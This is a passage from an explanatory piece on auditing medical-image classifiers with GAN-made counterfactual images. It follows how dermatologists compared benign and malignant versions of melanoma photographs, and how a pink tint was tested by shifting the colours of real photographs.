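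If the classifier really responds to eyeliner, then eyeliner is a confounder rather than an added change. In that case the picture is faithful and the classifier is at fault. However, the edit might also have slightly altered the skin or lashes, as with the glasses and the faint wrinkles. Photographs of the same people with and without make-up would show whether the eyeliner itself matters.

Experts can also find an explanation for almost any result once they have seen it. Corneal arcus, a pale ring around the cornea that becomes more common with age, lowered the prediction of poor blood sugar control, although blood sugar tends to rise with age. The panel suggested that the sickest patients had left the screening programme, leaving older patients who were unusually healthy. In the X-rays, a higher collarbone lowered the prediction of Black race. The panel discussed two mechanisms that both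 implied the opposite, then suggested that the mix of patients in the dataset might be responsible. These explanations may be right, and Lang and colleagues present them only as hypotheses, but if the panel could also have explained the opposite effects, its explanations are weak evidence for the effects it saw.

### What dermatologists recorded

DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*, also tested one of the experts' observations on real photographs. In their preprint, *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, they examined five classifiers that distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless look-alikes. Two of the classifiers came from smartphone apps.

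DeGrave and colleagues used Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration, the GAN method of Singla and colleagues, to make a benign and a malignant version of each photograph. In the original method, the network that judges realism compares an edited image with real images that get the same prediction. This encourages the generator to copy everything typical of those images, including features that the classifier ignores. DeGrave and colleagues had the network compare the edits with all real images instead, and they claim that every difference between the two versions therefore matters to the classifier. This claim is too strong, because a generator can still avoid unusual combinations, like the red pear, that look unreal. They say themselves that the generator may mix up skin tone and lighting.

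Two dermatologists, each with six years of experience, compared the pairs without knowing which version was meant to be malignant. They said which looked more like melanoma, then recorded every attribute that differed. They described the first 100 pairs in their own words, which the researchers grouped into a list of attributes for the remaining pairs. The study included an original photograph only if its edits succeeded for all five classifiers and had no obvious flaws. This left 92 ordinary photographs and 100 images taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying skin camera.

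The most frequent difference for every classifier was a darker lesion, which nearly always went with the malignant version, as a dermatologist would expect. Many pairs also differed in the number of colours in the lesion. Other differences had no clear medical basis:

- Hair was usually more prominent in the benign versions of the dermatoscope images.
- Darker skin around the lesion went with the malignant versions of the ordinary photographs. The dermatologists couldn't tell whether this reflected skin tone or lighting, and both would be worrying.
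- Pinker surrounding skin went with the benign versions for some classifiers and the malignant versions for others.

The dermatologists' verdicts were a poor guide to which classifier to trust. These verdicts agreed most often with Scanoma, one of the smartphone apps, although other classifiers were more accurate.

### From a pink tint to a test on real photographs

The pinker skin is the one difference that DeGrave and colleagues followed all the way to real data.

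| Step | What happened | Would this step expose an added change? |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | The generator made a benign and a malignant version, and the researchers checked that the classifier labelled them that way. | No, because some other difference could have changed the label. |
| Description | The dermatologists recorded that one version had pinker skin. | No, because an added change is just as visible. |
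| Counting | The researchers counted how often the pinker version was the benign one and how often the malignant one. | Only if it went both ways about equally often. |
| Interpretation | The tint often covered the whole image, so they attributed it to lighting or colour balance and not to inflamed skin. | No. |
| Test on real images | They shifted the colours of 20,260 real photographs and ran the classifiers again. | Yes, because the output would hardly change. |

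A program shifted the photographs' colour by moving every pixel a fixed distance in a chosen direction on a standard colour scale. It didn't use a generator, so no other feature could change with the tint. As the counterfactuals had suggested, making photographs pinker moved predictions towards benign for DeepDerm, a copy of a well-known academic classifier, and towards malignant for Scanoma. The pink tint therefore affects the classifiers' predictions. The test doesn't show that they respond to the surrounding skin in particular, though, because the lesion changed colour too.

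How often experts notice a difference is also a poor measure of how much it affects a classifier's output. The dermatologists recorded a difference in pinkness most often for a classifier modelled on a competition winner, in 42% of its pairs. But DeepDerm had the largest response to any of the colour shifts, with its output falling by 0.17.

The experiment validates only one of the attributes that DeGrave and colleagues found, although they conclude that it validates them all. They chose colour because a program can change it exactly, whereas no existing method could reliably add an irregular pigment pattern without changing anything else. They also retrained a generator and found that the same attributes differed, but this is weaker support because both generators learned from the same photographs.

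Some of the other attributes could still be tested without a generator. Photographing the same lesion under different lighting would help separate lighting from skin tone, and photographing it before and after shaving would isolate the effect of hair. The abstract of the paper by Lang and colleagues links predictions of abnormality to underexposed chest X-rays, but its results section links them to overexposed, darker ones. Anyone with the classifier could resolve this contradiction by darkening and brightening real X-rays and checking which way the prediction moves.

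These tests miss any features the experts did not describe. They also miss changes that are too subtle or strange for a dermatologist to notice, and DeGrave and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss patterns peculiar to AI for this reason.
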